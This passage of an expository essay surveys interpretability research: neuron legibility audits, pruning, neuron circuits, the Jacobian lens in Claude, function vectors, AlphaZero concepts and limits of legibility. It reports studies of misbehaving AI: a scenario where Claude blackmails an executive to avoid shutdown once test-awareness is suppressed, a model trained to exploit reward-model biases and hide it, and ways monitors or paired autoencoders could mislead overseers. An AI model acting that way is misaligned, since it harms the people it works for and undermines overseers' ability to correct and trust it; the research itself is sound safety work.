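Neurons in most current language models compute two weighted sums of the residual stream $x$ and multiply them, after passing the first through a smoothed version of ReLU:

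$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

If the first sum is 3 and the second is 2, the activation is 5.7. If the second is −2, the activation is −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output direction from the stream instead of adding it. Because positive and negative activations can have different effects, Cammarata counts each neuron as having two "poles".

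In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles have one main function, though many also have minor, closely related ones. About 7% are split between two related functions, and the remaining 2–4% are still unexplained. By contrast, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure. The two studies used different models, tools and standards, so the difference does not measure how much more legible models have become.

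The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to text about the *Titanic* and weakly to text about other voyages and steam engines, so whether it counts as responding to one topic or several depends on the cutoff. The figure also depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one feature. Cammarata discusses both problems and advises against treating the number as precise.

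A better test of legibility is whether a neuron's description can be used to predict which new texts will activate it. DeepTech describes a test in which an AI agent studied a neuron and wrote a description of it. A second agent, which could not see the neuron's weights or activations, used the description to write new texts that should activate the neuron and similar ones that should not. For 200 randomly chosen neurons, counting only descriptions that could be evaluated, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the texts meant not to. The descriptions were therefore often, but not always, enough to predict how a neuron would respond to new text.

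### Goodfire's larger study

In November, Cammarata and four colleagues published more systematic tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses a router to select a few experts for each token. When the team kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the selected experts at every layer and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

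This suggests that a description can concentrate on strong activations, but 2.9% is not negligible. Suppose the model's loss is 2, of which 1 is the floor that no training can remove, and use the same illustrative exponent of 0.05 as for SAEs. The loss rises by 0.058, and the pruned model performs like one trained with about a third of the compute:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1.058}\right)^{20} \approx 0.32$$

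Average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities. Part of the paper is about restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those in which both weighted sums are negative. These are often weak; for example, if the sums are −3 and −2, the activation is only 0.28. Pruning by strength may therefore remove something needed for reasoning.

Tigges and colleagues next asked how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one with far more causal influence than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

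A model given an AI agent's description of a neuron could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but the passages that didn't were random text, which is easier to rule out than text that almost fits the description. A harder test used the description to simulate a strongly active neuron token by token. Replacing the neuron with its simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

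### How many neurons a model needs

The pruning result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table covers the dense models, which have no experts and use all their neurons on every token.

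| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In every family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The largest Gemma model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, that would be too many for a person to read to understand one token. SAEs typically have about 100 active latents per layer, though they also lose more of the model's performance.

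Mixture-of-experts models offer some evidence that a different architecture can make neurons less polysemantic. inneratom-ai found that the strongest activations of expert neurons fall on unusually few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router had sent to the expert. In two models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens instead of the router. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting.

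A neuron in an expert that receives only computer code may need just a short description, even if it would also respond to scripture. That description is useful only to someone who knows what the gate let through, as with the gating that Tye and colleagues propose for the brain. In the model that Goodfire tested, the router's choice depends much less on the token's identity, so this explanation may not apply there. Cammarata found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar.

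The Goodfire model also has a "shared expert" that processes every token, and the pruning test left it untouched. Including the shared expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

### Small circuits for narrow tasks

Far fewer neurons can be enough to explain one specific choice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let $m$ be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. To test a proposed circuit, the team set every component outside it to its average activity over the dataset and measured how much of the preference remained:

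$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{none}}$ is the result when every component is set to its average. If the full model gives 4, the circuit alone gives 3.8 and averaging every component gives 0, faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with the circuit averaged out. It should be close to zero, since a high value means other components can perform the same task.

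Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs over neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to researchers examining the combined output of a layer's neurons instead of each neuron's activation. Each neuron adds a vector with thousands of entries to that output, so one neuron's effect can look like a small change in every coordinate. Using activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

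The other reason was the method for ranking components. Integrated Gradients, the usual choice, moves a component's activity in steps from its value on one prompt ("The parent") to its value on another ("The parents") and averages the effect on $m$ over the steps. The result can be noisy. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations for each prompt and needs only one pass. It scores each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation by the sensitivity of $m$ to that neuron. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits. The researchers used the approximation only to choose the neurons and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

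Another advantage of neuron circuits is that they have no reconstruction error, because neurons are part of the model itself. An SAE circuit can include the SAE's reconstruction error as one of its parts. Nobody can label that part, and the count does not reflect this problem.

The 200-neuron circuit is compatible with the much larger numbers from pruning. Agreement prompts differ mainly in whether a noun is singular or plural, and setting a neuron to its average preserves whatever the prompts have in common. The circuit therefore explains the choice between two verbs, while the other neurons still provide information the prompts share, such as that the text is an English sentence. Preserving predictions on ordinary text requires all of this information at once, so pruning has to keep more neurons.

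Arora and colleagues also traced a two-step task from Lindsey and colleagues, in which a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the unspoken step from city to state, and changing their activity changed the answer. This task is more relevant to abstract computation than verb agreement is, although a person would again expect the intermediate step and can name it.

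### Naming neurons and explaining behavior

Many late neurons are easier to describe by what they add to the output than by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron at layer 28 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B that responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

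Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is hard to reconcile with Oskin's finding that concept directions in small transformers rotated by about 29° per layer. The models differ greatly in size, and a direction could keep its meaning despite some rotation, but the disagreement affects whether one set of names can be used for a whole network.

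Facts were harder to localize. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. A person can therefore interpret most of the neurons individually and still have to work out how they jointly produce the answer. A companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, as did SAE latents, but that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

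MIT Technology Review collected several responses to Cammarata's essay (*Media Monitor*, 2026). In October, before the companion study supplied measurements, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. This need not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because describing what neurons do is only a small part of explaining how they work together. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata said it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

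Another objection concerns the texts that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a good explanation should predict a model's behavior in new situations better than reading the prompt does. The post proposes testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model must learn within the prompt. The last of these resembles Zeng and Wang's task, in which language models had to infer the context from earlier trials. A neuron with a clear function in ordinary text might do something else on such inputs.

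Descriptions of neurons need the same controls as descriptions of SAE latents. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and standard analyses found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can likewise produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. Goodfire's simulation test is more demanding than predicting when a neuron is active, because it measures whether the description captures what the trained model uses.

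Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Arora and colleagues' support is valuable partly because they work at Transluce and Stanford, not at Goodfire.

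### If legibility depends on design

Cammarata used architectural changes that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and legibility was a side effect. If the result holds, a late layer may be illegible more because of the network's design than because of the computation it performs. Saha and colleagues found something similar in recurrent networks, where tasks separated by neuron in softplus networks but only after a rotation in tanh networks.

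This weakens premise (5), that no method could recover late computation in legible form, and limits how far evidence from older networks such as GPT-2 small applies to current ones. Favorable results may not carry over either, since, as testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether these techniques work on their unpublished architectures. To defend the premise, someone would have to show that the same computation stays illegible in every architecture capable of it, or at least in those that people are likely to build.

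However, legible neurons would not refute the neuroscience behind premise (1). Rigotti and colleagues found a prefrontal neuron that responds to "A or D after C, in the recall task". It mixes variables nonlinearly, but an audit like Cammarata's might still count it as having a single function. The harder problem is how many such neurons a person would have to consider together to explain a decision.

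## Whether goal-relevant variables can be found and named

Explaining a decision requires identifying the variables that determined it, but not describing every neuron involved. A variable is goal-relevant if changing it changes which action or answer the network selects. For example, "spider" is goal-relevant when the question is how many legs the animal has, and so is the rule that currently applies in a monkey's task.

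To show that a variable is goal-relevant, researchers have to intervene on it and check that the output changes to match the new value. A decoder's accuracy isn't enough, because a network may not depend on the direction that the decoder reads, as in Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks. If replacing "spider" with "ant" changed "8" to nonsense instead of "6", it would show only that the replacement had disturbed the model.

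### How the Jacobian lens works

Anthropic's researchers made many such interventions on Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used the Jacobian lens, a method for finding directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ alters the final layer's stream at that token and at every later one. If the change is small enough, its effect is nearly linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. The lens averages this matrix over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

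$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding $W_U$ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. To read the stream $h_\ell$, the researchers compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)\bigr)$$

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a list of words, ranked by how strongly the activity favors saying them.

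Averaging over prompts separates a concept from its uses in particular prompts. More "spider" activity might raise the score of "8" in one prompt and the score of "venom" in another. Over many prompts these effects largely cancel out, leaving the tendency to output "spider". Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix would give the logit lens, which assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the output.

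To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each concept's direction the stream contains and exchange the amounts. If the stream has 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", they subtract 2.8 units of the "spider" direction and add 2.8 units of the "ant" direction. Everything perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

### Where the lens works and how much it covers

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens produced mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, it showed words that persisted across tokens and often appeared in neither the prompt nor the next token. This range includes most of the last third of the layers, where the argument from neuroscience predicts that interpretation will be difficult. It ends where the model starts producing its output, much as the first of Oskin's two phases does.

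A test without the lens also found a change at the start of this band. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors. In early layers, the activity changed gradually with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to the activity for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed.

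The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activity that the lens can describe. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of lens directions could reproduce any activity. The J-space includes only activity that a few lens directions, usually at most 25, can reproduce with non-negative weights. This makes the lens a sparse dictionary whose entries come from the vocabulary instead of from training on activity.

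In the useful band, a median of about 25 lens directions were active at once. They explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Many were redundant. For example, reading "shark" also activated "whale" and "ocean". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point across the band, and one or two in any single layer.

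### Changing a decision

The two-step swaps worked in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5, 70% on the larger Opus 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step ("spider") took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer ("8"), so the intermediate swap does not work merely because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8".

The model can also use one direction to answer several questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the answer matching the new concept 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match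 the lens.

Some of the variables were closer to a choice of action. In one experiment, the model was given a record of choices between A and B that ended with A, and was told that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. It then had to repeat its choice or switch. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Exchanging the two reversed the model's choice in both cases. The experiment used a single pair of prompts, but the strategy is a clear example of a named, goal-relevant variable.

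The word used to name a direction may not show what the direction does. The researchers wrote sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, which implied France. They then asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early part of the band hardly affected the model's ability to name the implied country, but the model said "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. Removing it from the late part made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. The direction therefore seems to help the model avoid the word in the early part of the band and say it in the late part.

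In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, and the share of runs in which it described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%. Its suspicion that the scenario was artificial apparently contributed to its good behavior.

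In an invited response to the study, Neel Nanda offers a simpler explanation for part of this effect. The model reasons in writing before it acts, so preventing it from writing "test" would change its later reasoning even if the direction had no other role.

### Deleting the J-space

To see what the model could do without these contents, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every token in a range of layers. They left in the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid blocking its answer. The model still wrote fluently. Its scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage stayed about the same, but with the strongest deletion, its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Its performance on summarization, translation and sonnet writing fell below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Its performance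 on math problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space. But deleting the J-space also lowered scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, below those of Haiku 4.5. Most of the tasks on which performance held up provide the answer as an option or in a passage, while most of those on which it fell require the model to produce the answer. The deletion spared only candidates for the next token, so it may also have removed words the model would have written slightly later. Targeted swaps give clearer evidence about reasoning.

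One set of swaps used passages in Spanish. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model misidentify the language and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all these tasks, so even a correct reading doesn't show that the model is using the word for the task at hand.

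### What stays outside

The model also needs to track how many characters a line contains to break it in the right place. While the model continued a passage with line breaks, no count appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the break. When asked for the count, the model placed it in the J-space, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

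The line break is a choice of token, so the count is goal-relevant by the definition above. The lens misses the count, even though it is easy to name. The researchers also compared the lens with SAE latents and found that at most about 15% of latents at any layer aligned with the J-space, not counting those that mainly promote the next token. Many of the others tracked details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation, so activity outside the J-space can be interpreted with other methods.

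In another experiment, the model was asked to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, and "python" appeared much more strongly in the lens. The output of a linear decoder for Python that used only activity outside the J-space barely changed, though the decoder responded strongly to real Python. A monitor that relied on the lens alone could therefore report an imagined property as real.

### Does a lens made of words guarantee legible results?

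Every direction in the lens has a word attached, so everything the method finds has a name. The researchers also tested it mainly on intermediate steps with one-word names. Neither the lens nor these tests could reveal an abstract variable that has no word. Even though both favored variables that are easy to name, the researchers could not make sense of some readings.

The method does not guarantee that the words fit the situation or that the model reasons with them. But in the test that swapped the two parts of an intermediate step separately, swapping the part outside the J-space succeeded 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers held the word-linked part fixed. In these questions, the part outside the J-space worked mostly by influencing the word-linked part.

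Some of the lens's limitations are easy to fix. It shows "blackmail" only as the fragment "black", because the word has more than one token. For longer words, the researchers built "template" directions by averaging the model's activity just before it would write the word and correcting for how activity normally varies. These directions worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the ordinary lens did worse as words got longer. Replacing the "Tchaikovsky" direction with the "Beethoven" one changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German.

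A lens's vocabulary also affects what researchers can find with it. Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" are single tokens in the Qwen 3.6 27B model. Nanda's team found these tokens active on puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text, and steering the model away from them made it miss puns more often. Removing the tokens' directions had little effect, so the result is preliminary. If it holds, these tokens name an operation that the model performs, and a lens with only English tokens would probably have missed it.

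Nanda's team reproduced the main pattern of the Claude study in Qwen, but not the results on poetry and arithmetic. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have related directions. The causal evidence for named intermediate steps is therefore stronger in Claude than in Qwen.

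### The comparison with the brain

The study takes its main idea from a theory that Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop. It holds that many specialized processes run in parallel in the brain, and that information becomes available for speech and flexible reasoning when it enters a shared workspace. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the J-space a landmark finding. They also describe its activity as "spiky", with most directions quiet and a few very active, as they would expect from a continuous system that behaves as if it used discrete symbols. Sparse dictionaries are well suited to representing this kind of activity.

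They see an important structural difference between the two workspaces. The J-space consists of overlapping directions spread over ordinary neurons, whereas their theory predicts dedicated cells with long connections, which are especially common in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. They think researchers should use large recordings to test whether the prefrontal cortex also uses overlapping directions. Premise (2) requires the two codes to be alike, and until that test is done, the similarity in function is weak evidence that they are.

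Dehaene and Naccache also warn that people often misdescribe how they reached a conclusion. Language models do this too. When a model explains how it added two numbers, the method it describes bears little resemblance to the one it used. A readable workspace may likewise show only part of a computation.

### Vectors that encode a task

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied variables that are harder to see through a word lens. A function vector encodes a task, such as "give the capital", instead of an answer. To make one, Nadaf took a model's average activity on 15 prompts with solved examples and subtracted its average on 15 prompts without any:

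$$v_{\text{task}} = \bar{h}_{\text{with examples}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without examples}}$$

Adding this vector to the last token of a new prompt (steering) can make the model perform the task. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on each of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for 72 cases in total. Steering counted as working if accuracy exceeded 10%, and the logit lens counted as working if the right token was among its top ten more than 10% of the time at its best layer.

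| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens misses the answer | 10 | 1 |

For capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, but the lens found the answer at most 6% of the time without steering and 8% with it. The 8% is surprising because the logit lens at the last layer is essentially the model's own next-token prediction, so it should find the capital if the model is about to write it. However, steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens had to find one particular token. This difference in scoring may explain some of the gap.

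Nadaf next trained a small nonlinear network to read the answers from unsteered activity, and compared it with an identical network trained on shuffled answers. The nonlinear decoder recovered five of the ten cases that the lens had missed. Nadaf gives the best layer for three of them:

| Model and task | Best layer | Nonlinear decoder | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct), first letter of a word | 38 of 42 | 91% | 35% |
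| Llama 3.1 8B (instruct), first letter of a word | 32 of 32 | 49% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base), capital of a country | 2 of 32 | 40% | 13% |

The two late cases resemble what the neuroscience argument predicts, in that the answer is present near the output but the unembedding can't decode it. They don't show that the code is nonlinear, because the nonlinear decoder was trained on the answers and the study's lenses were not. A linear decoder trained on the same answers might have worked equally well.

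The five remaining cases are weaker evidence of an unreadable code than they appear. Three involve an object's color. There are so few common colors that the shuffled control scored 88–99% by listing the most frequent ones, which left the real decoder almost no room to do better.

Function vectors are goal-relevant, since adding one changes what the model does. When Nadaf converted them into words, even the most effective ones gave incoherent lists. The vectors worked best in early layers, and later layers turned the task into an answer. A monitor that reads only words could miss such a variable, although a person can name it easily because the researcher chose the task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* cites earlier work in which function vectors did correspond to words, so this failure may not be general.

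### Concepts in a chess network

Language models learn from human text, which may be why people can name so many of their variables. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested how much of its knowledge matches human concepts in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They trained linear decoders at each layer, and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, for concepts such as whether the king is in check, whether checkmate is threatened, and which side has the stronger pieces.

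Decoders could read many of these concepts from the network, and they often became more accurate over the early layers. But as training continued, a standard score for each side's pieces became harder to read from the later layers. AlphaZero may have replaced this score with something more useful, or discarded it after using it. The decoders can't distinguish these possibilities, and they don't show which concepts affect a move.

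Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people might not have in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared its activity on the best continuation, $z^+$, with its activity on a worse one, $z^-$. They then looked for a direction $v$ with few nonzero entries that always scored the better continuation at least as high:

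$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z^+ \ge v \cdot z^-$$

They kept a direction only if it was teachable and new. A direction counted as teachable if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves in positions that strongly expressed the concept after training on other such positions. It counted as new if activity from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than activity from human games could.

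Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions illustrating some of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions. All four improved, but practice may explain part of this, since there were so few players and no comparison group. The players learned from examples and did not need a name for the concept. "Legible" here means describable in words or simple rules, and a grandmaster who can recognize a good move may not be able to describe the concept that way.

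### Finding a hidden objective

In the previous cases, researchers mostly began with a variable already in mind. Samuel Marks and colleagues set a harder test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models prefer them that way. It also exploited biases it had read about but never been trained to exploit, which suggests a general objective instead of a list of habits.

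Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. SAEs helped auditors find latents related to biases in reward models, and those latents led them to relevant training documents. But the successful teams also relied heavily on searching the training data, so the audit doesn't show that SAEs alone would have been enough.

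Anthropic's team later applied the Jacobian lens to the same model. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's responses, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". The lens showed neither word in a comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model. The team knew the objective in advance, so its task was easier than the auditors'. Nanda was impressed but cautions that training a model on a narrow topic can make it represent that topic all the time. A goal that arises in ordinary training might be harder to detect.

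### Descriptions without a list of features

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't use a fixed list of features. One language model, $V$, writes a description of an activity vector $h$, and another, $R$, tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training makes the reconstruction error small:

$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

A description can include relations that a list of words leaves out. The features "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all be active without showing how the model connects them, while a description can specify that the spider has eight legs.

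A false description can still produce an accurate reconstruction. Because the two models are trained together, they can develop a private code. If $V$ wrote "the user is angry" whenever the activity had some property it could not describe, $R$ could learn to reconstruct that property from the phrase. The reconstruction error would be small, but a person reading the description would form a false belief about the user.

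The J-space researchers built an "oracle lens" as a partial remedy. They trained a model to turn phrases into the corresponding template directions, then froze it while training a second model to write phrases. This makes a private code harder to develop. However, the phrases explained only 31% of the variance, after a correction for how activity normally varies, and the researchers say that natural language autoencoders reconstruct activity considerably better. In the blackmail scenario, the oracle lens produced "personal leverage over him", while the ordinary lens could show only separate words. Researchers could check such a phrase by changing it, rebuilding the activity and seeing whether the model's behavior changes to match.

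### What the names leave out

The cases differ in how researchers arrived at a name and in what they still could not explain.

| Case | What researchers found | Source of the name | What remained unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-space | Steps and strategies that change the answer when swapped | The model's vocabulary | How the model computes them |
| Function vectors | Directions that make a model do a task | The researchers' choice of task | How later layers carry out the task |
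| New AlphaZero concepts | Patterns that grandmasters could learn | None needed; players learned from examples | A rule for when each pattern applies |
| Hidden objective | An aim the model concealed | Training documents and related latents | How the aim affects each answer |
| Language autoencoders | Text from which activity can be rebuilt | A language model's own wording | Which statements are true |

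Premise (4), that sparse dictionaries miss abstract, goal-relevant computation, is wrong as a general claim about variables. The Jacobian lens, a sparse dictionary, finds intermediate steps and at least one strategy in a band that includes most of the late layers. When researchers swap these contents, the model's answer often changes in the way one would expect from the words that name them.

The premise is more plausible for SAEs, which could lose much of the J-space with little drop in their reconstruction scores. But SAEs do capture some of it. In the early part of the useful band, the next layer's neurons amplified the latents most aligned with the J-space even more than they amplified the lens directions. The researchers suggest that these latents may match the model's real workspace better than directions tied to single words do.

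The premise is best supported when "computation" means the process that connects the variables. Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and places the lens in the first group. In the experiment with A and B, the lens shows that Claude has settled on "switch" before it answers, but not how Claude reached that decision from a record of past choices and the word "sad".

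## Arguments that legibility has limits in principle

If premise (5) is true, then for some late computation no future method can reveal both what the model decides and how it reaches that decision. Four arguments for the premise concern the number of possible combinations, the width that computation requires, the lack of a unique decomposition, and the limits of human concepts. Each combines a fact with assumptions that are easier to doubt.

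The arguments also differ in what they would rule out if correct. A result might show that sparse dictionaries cannot decompose the computation, that no description of it is short enough to read, or that humans could not understand it even from a short description.

### Too many combinations to list

The simplest argument counts combinations of variables:

- $V$ two-valued variables have $2^V$ combinations of values (proved).
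- A late layer can respond to each combination in its own way (assumed).
- Explaining the layer means stating its response to each combination (assumed).
- Nobody can read a list of a billion responses, which is its length at $V = 30$ (assumed, but hard to dispute).
- So no readable explanation of such a layer exists.

A more careful count also covers explanations that are rules instead of lists. A yes/no response to $V$ binary variables is a table with $2^V$ entries, so there are $2^{2^V}$ possible responses. In any fixed language, there are fewer than $2^L$ descriptions shorter than $L$ bits. Setting $L = 2^V - 10$ shows that fewer than one response in 1,000 has a description more than 10 bits shorter than its full table. For 20 variables, the table has about a million bits, as many as 130,000 characters of plain text. For 30 variables, it is about a thousand times longer.

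The theorem covers all descriptions, including ones that no current method can produce, but it concerns typical responses, and a trained network's responses are not typical. Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion parameters, which take up 128 billion bits at 16 bits each. A table for an arbitrary response to 37 variables takes up 137 billion bits, so the model cannot produce most of the possible responses to 37 variables. The responses it does produce have a description no longer than its weights, but that is still far too long to read, so a network's finite size does not make it legible.

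Training narrows the possibilities further. Sixty variables have about 10¹⁸ combinations, far more than the number of tokens in any training set. A network that responds correctly to combinations absent from its training data cannot have memorized them individually. Gating would also reduce the number of combinations by limiting the variables that mix at any moment.

A rule can also be much shorter than the list it generates. Suppose a neuron is active only when an odd number of 20 variables are true. A table of its output for every combination of those variables has about a million entries. If all combinations are equally common, knowing 19 of the variables doesn't help predict whether the neuron is active, so this is an extreme form of nonlinear mixing. Yet a person can learn the rule from one sentence and apply it by counting. Similarly, children learn a procedure for addition that can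 generate the million-entry table of sums for all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999.

A dictionary with one latent per combination, like the one with 1,024 latents for ten variables, would contain the table without revealing the rule, which is a weakness of the dictionary. The counting argument leaves open whether networks learn some responses that no short rule generates, and it gives no estimate of how many.

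### More width to compute than to store

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) compares the width a network needs to store features with the width it needs to compute them. The main task has $m$ yes/no inputs and $m'$ outputs. Each output is assigned a pair of inputs and should be "yes" only when both inputs are. Different versions of the task use different pairs or order them differently. A single architecture has to handle every version, so its parameters must specify which version it computes.

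Ignoring constant factors, and with a fixed number of features active at once, the widths are:

| | Width that is enough | Width that is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Storing $m'$ features | $\log m'$ | – |
| Computing $m'$ features | $\sqrt{m'}\,\log m'$ | $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ |

Increasing the number of features from a million to a trillion doubles the width sufficient for storage but multiplies the width necessary for computation by about 1,400.

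The lower bound comes from counting the possible versions of the task. A million different outputs have $10^6!$ possible orders, and each order is a separate version. Two versions cannot share the same parameters, because the network would get at least one of them wrong. Most versions therefore need about $\log_2(10^6!)$ bits of parameters, or 18.5 million. If the number of square matrices and the number of bits per parameter are fixed, the network must be wide enough to hold that many bits. Adler and Shavit proved that the bound grows at the same rate if the network may be wrong on a fixed share, less than half, of a specified set of inputs.

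They also designed a network that nearly reaches the bound. In its simplest form, each output has its own random set of neurons, and the network sends both of that output's inputs to every neuron in the set. Each neuron adds its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The sets overlap, which causes interference, but averaging over each set and applying a threshold removes it. Researchers later found the same mechanism in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

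As support for premise (5), the argument would run like this:

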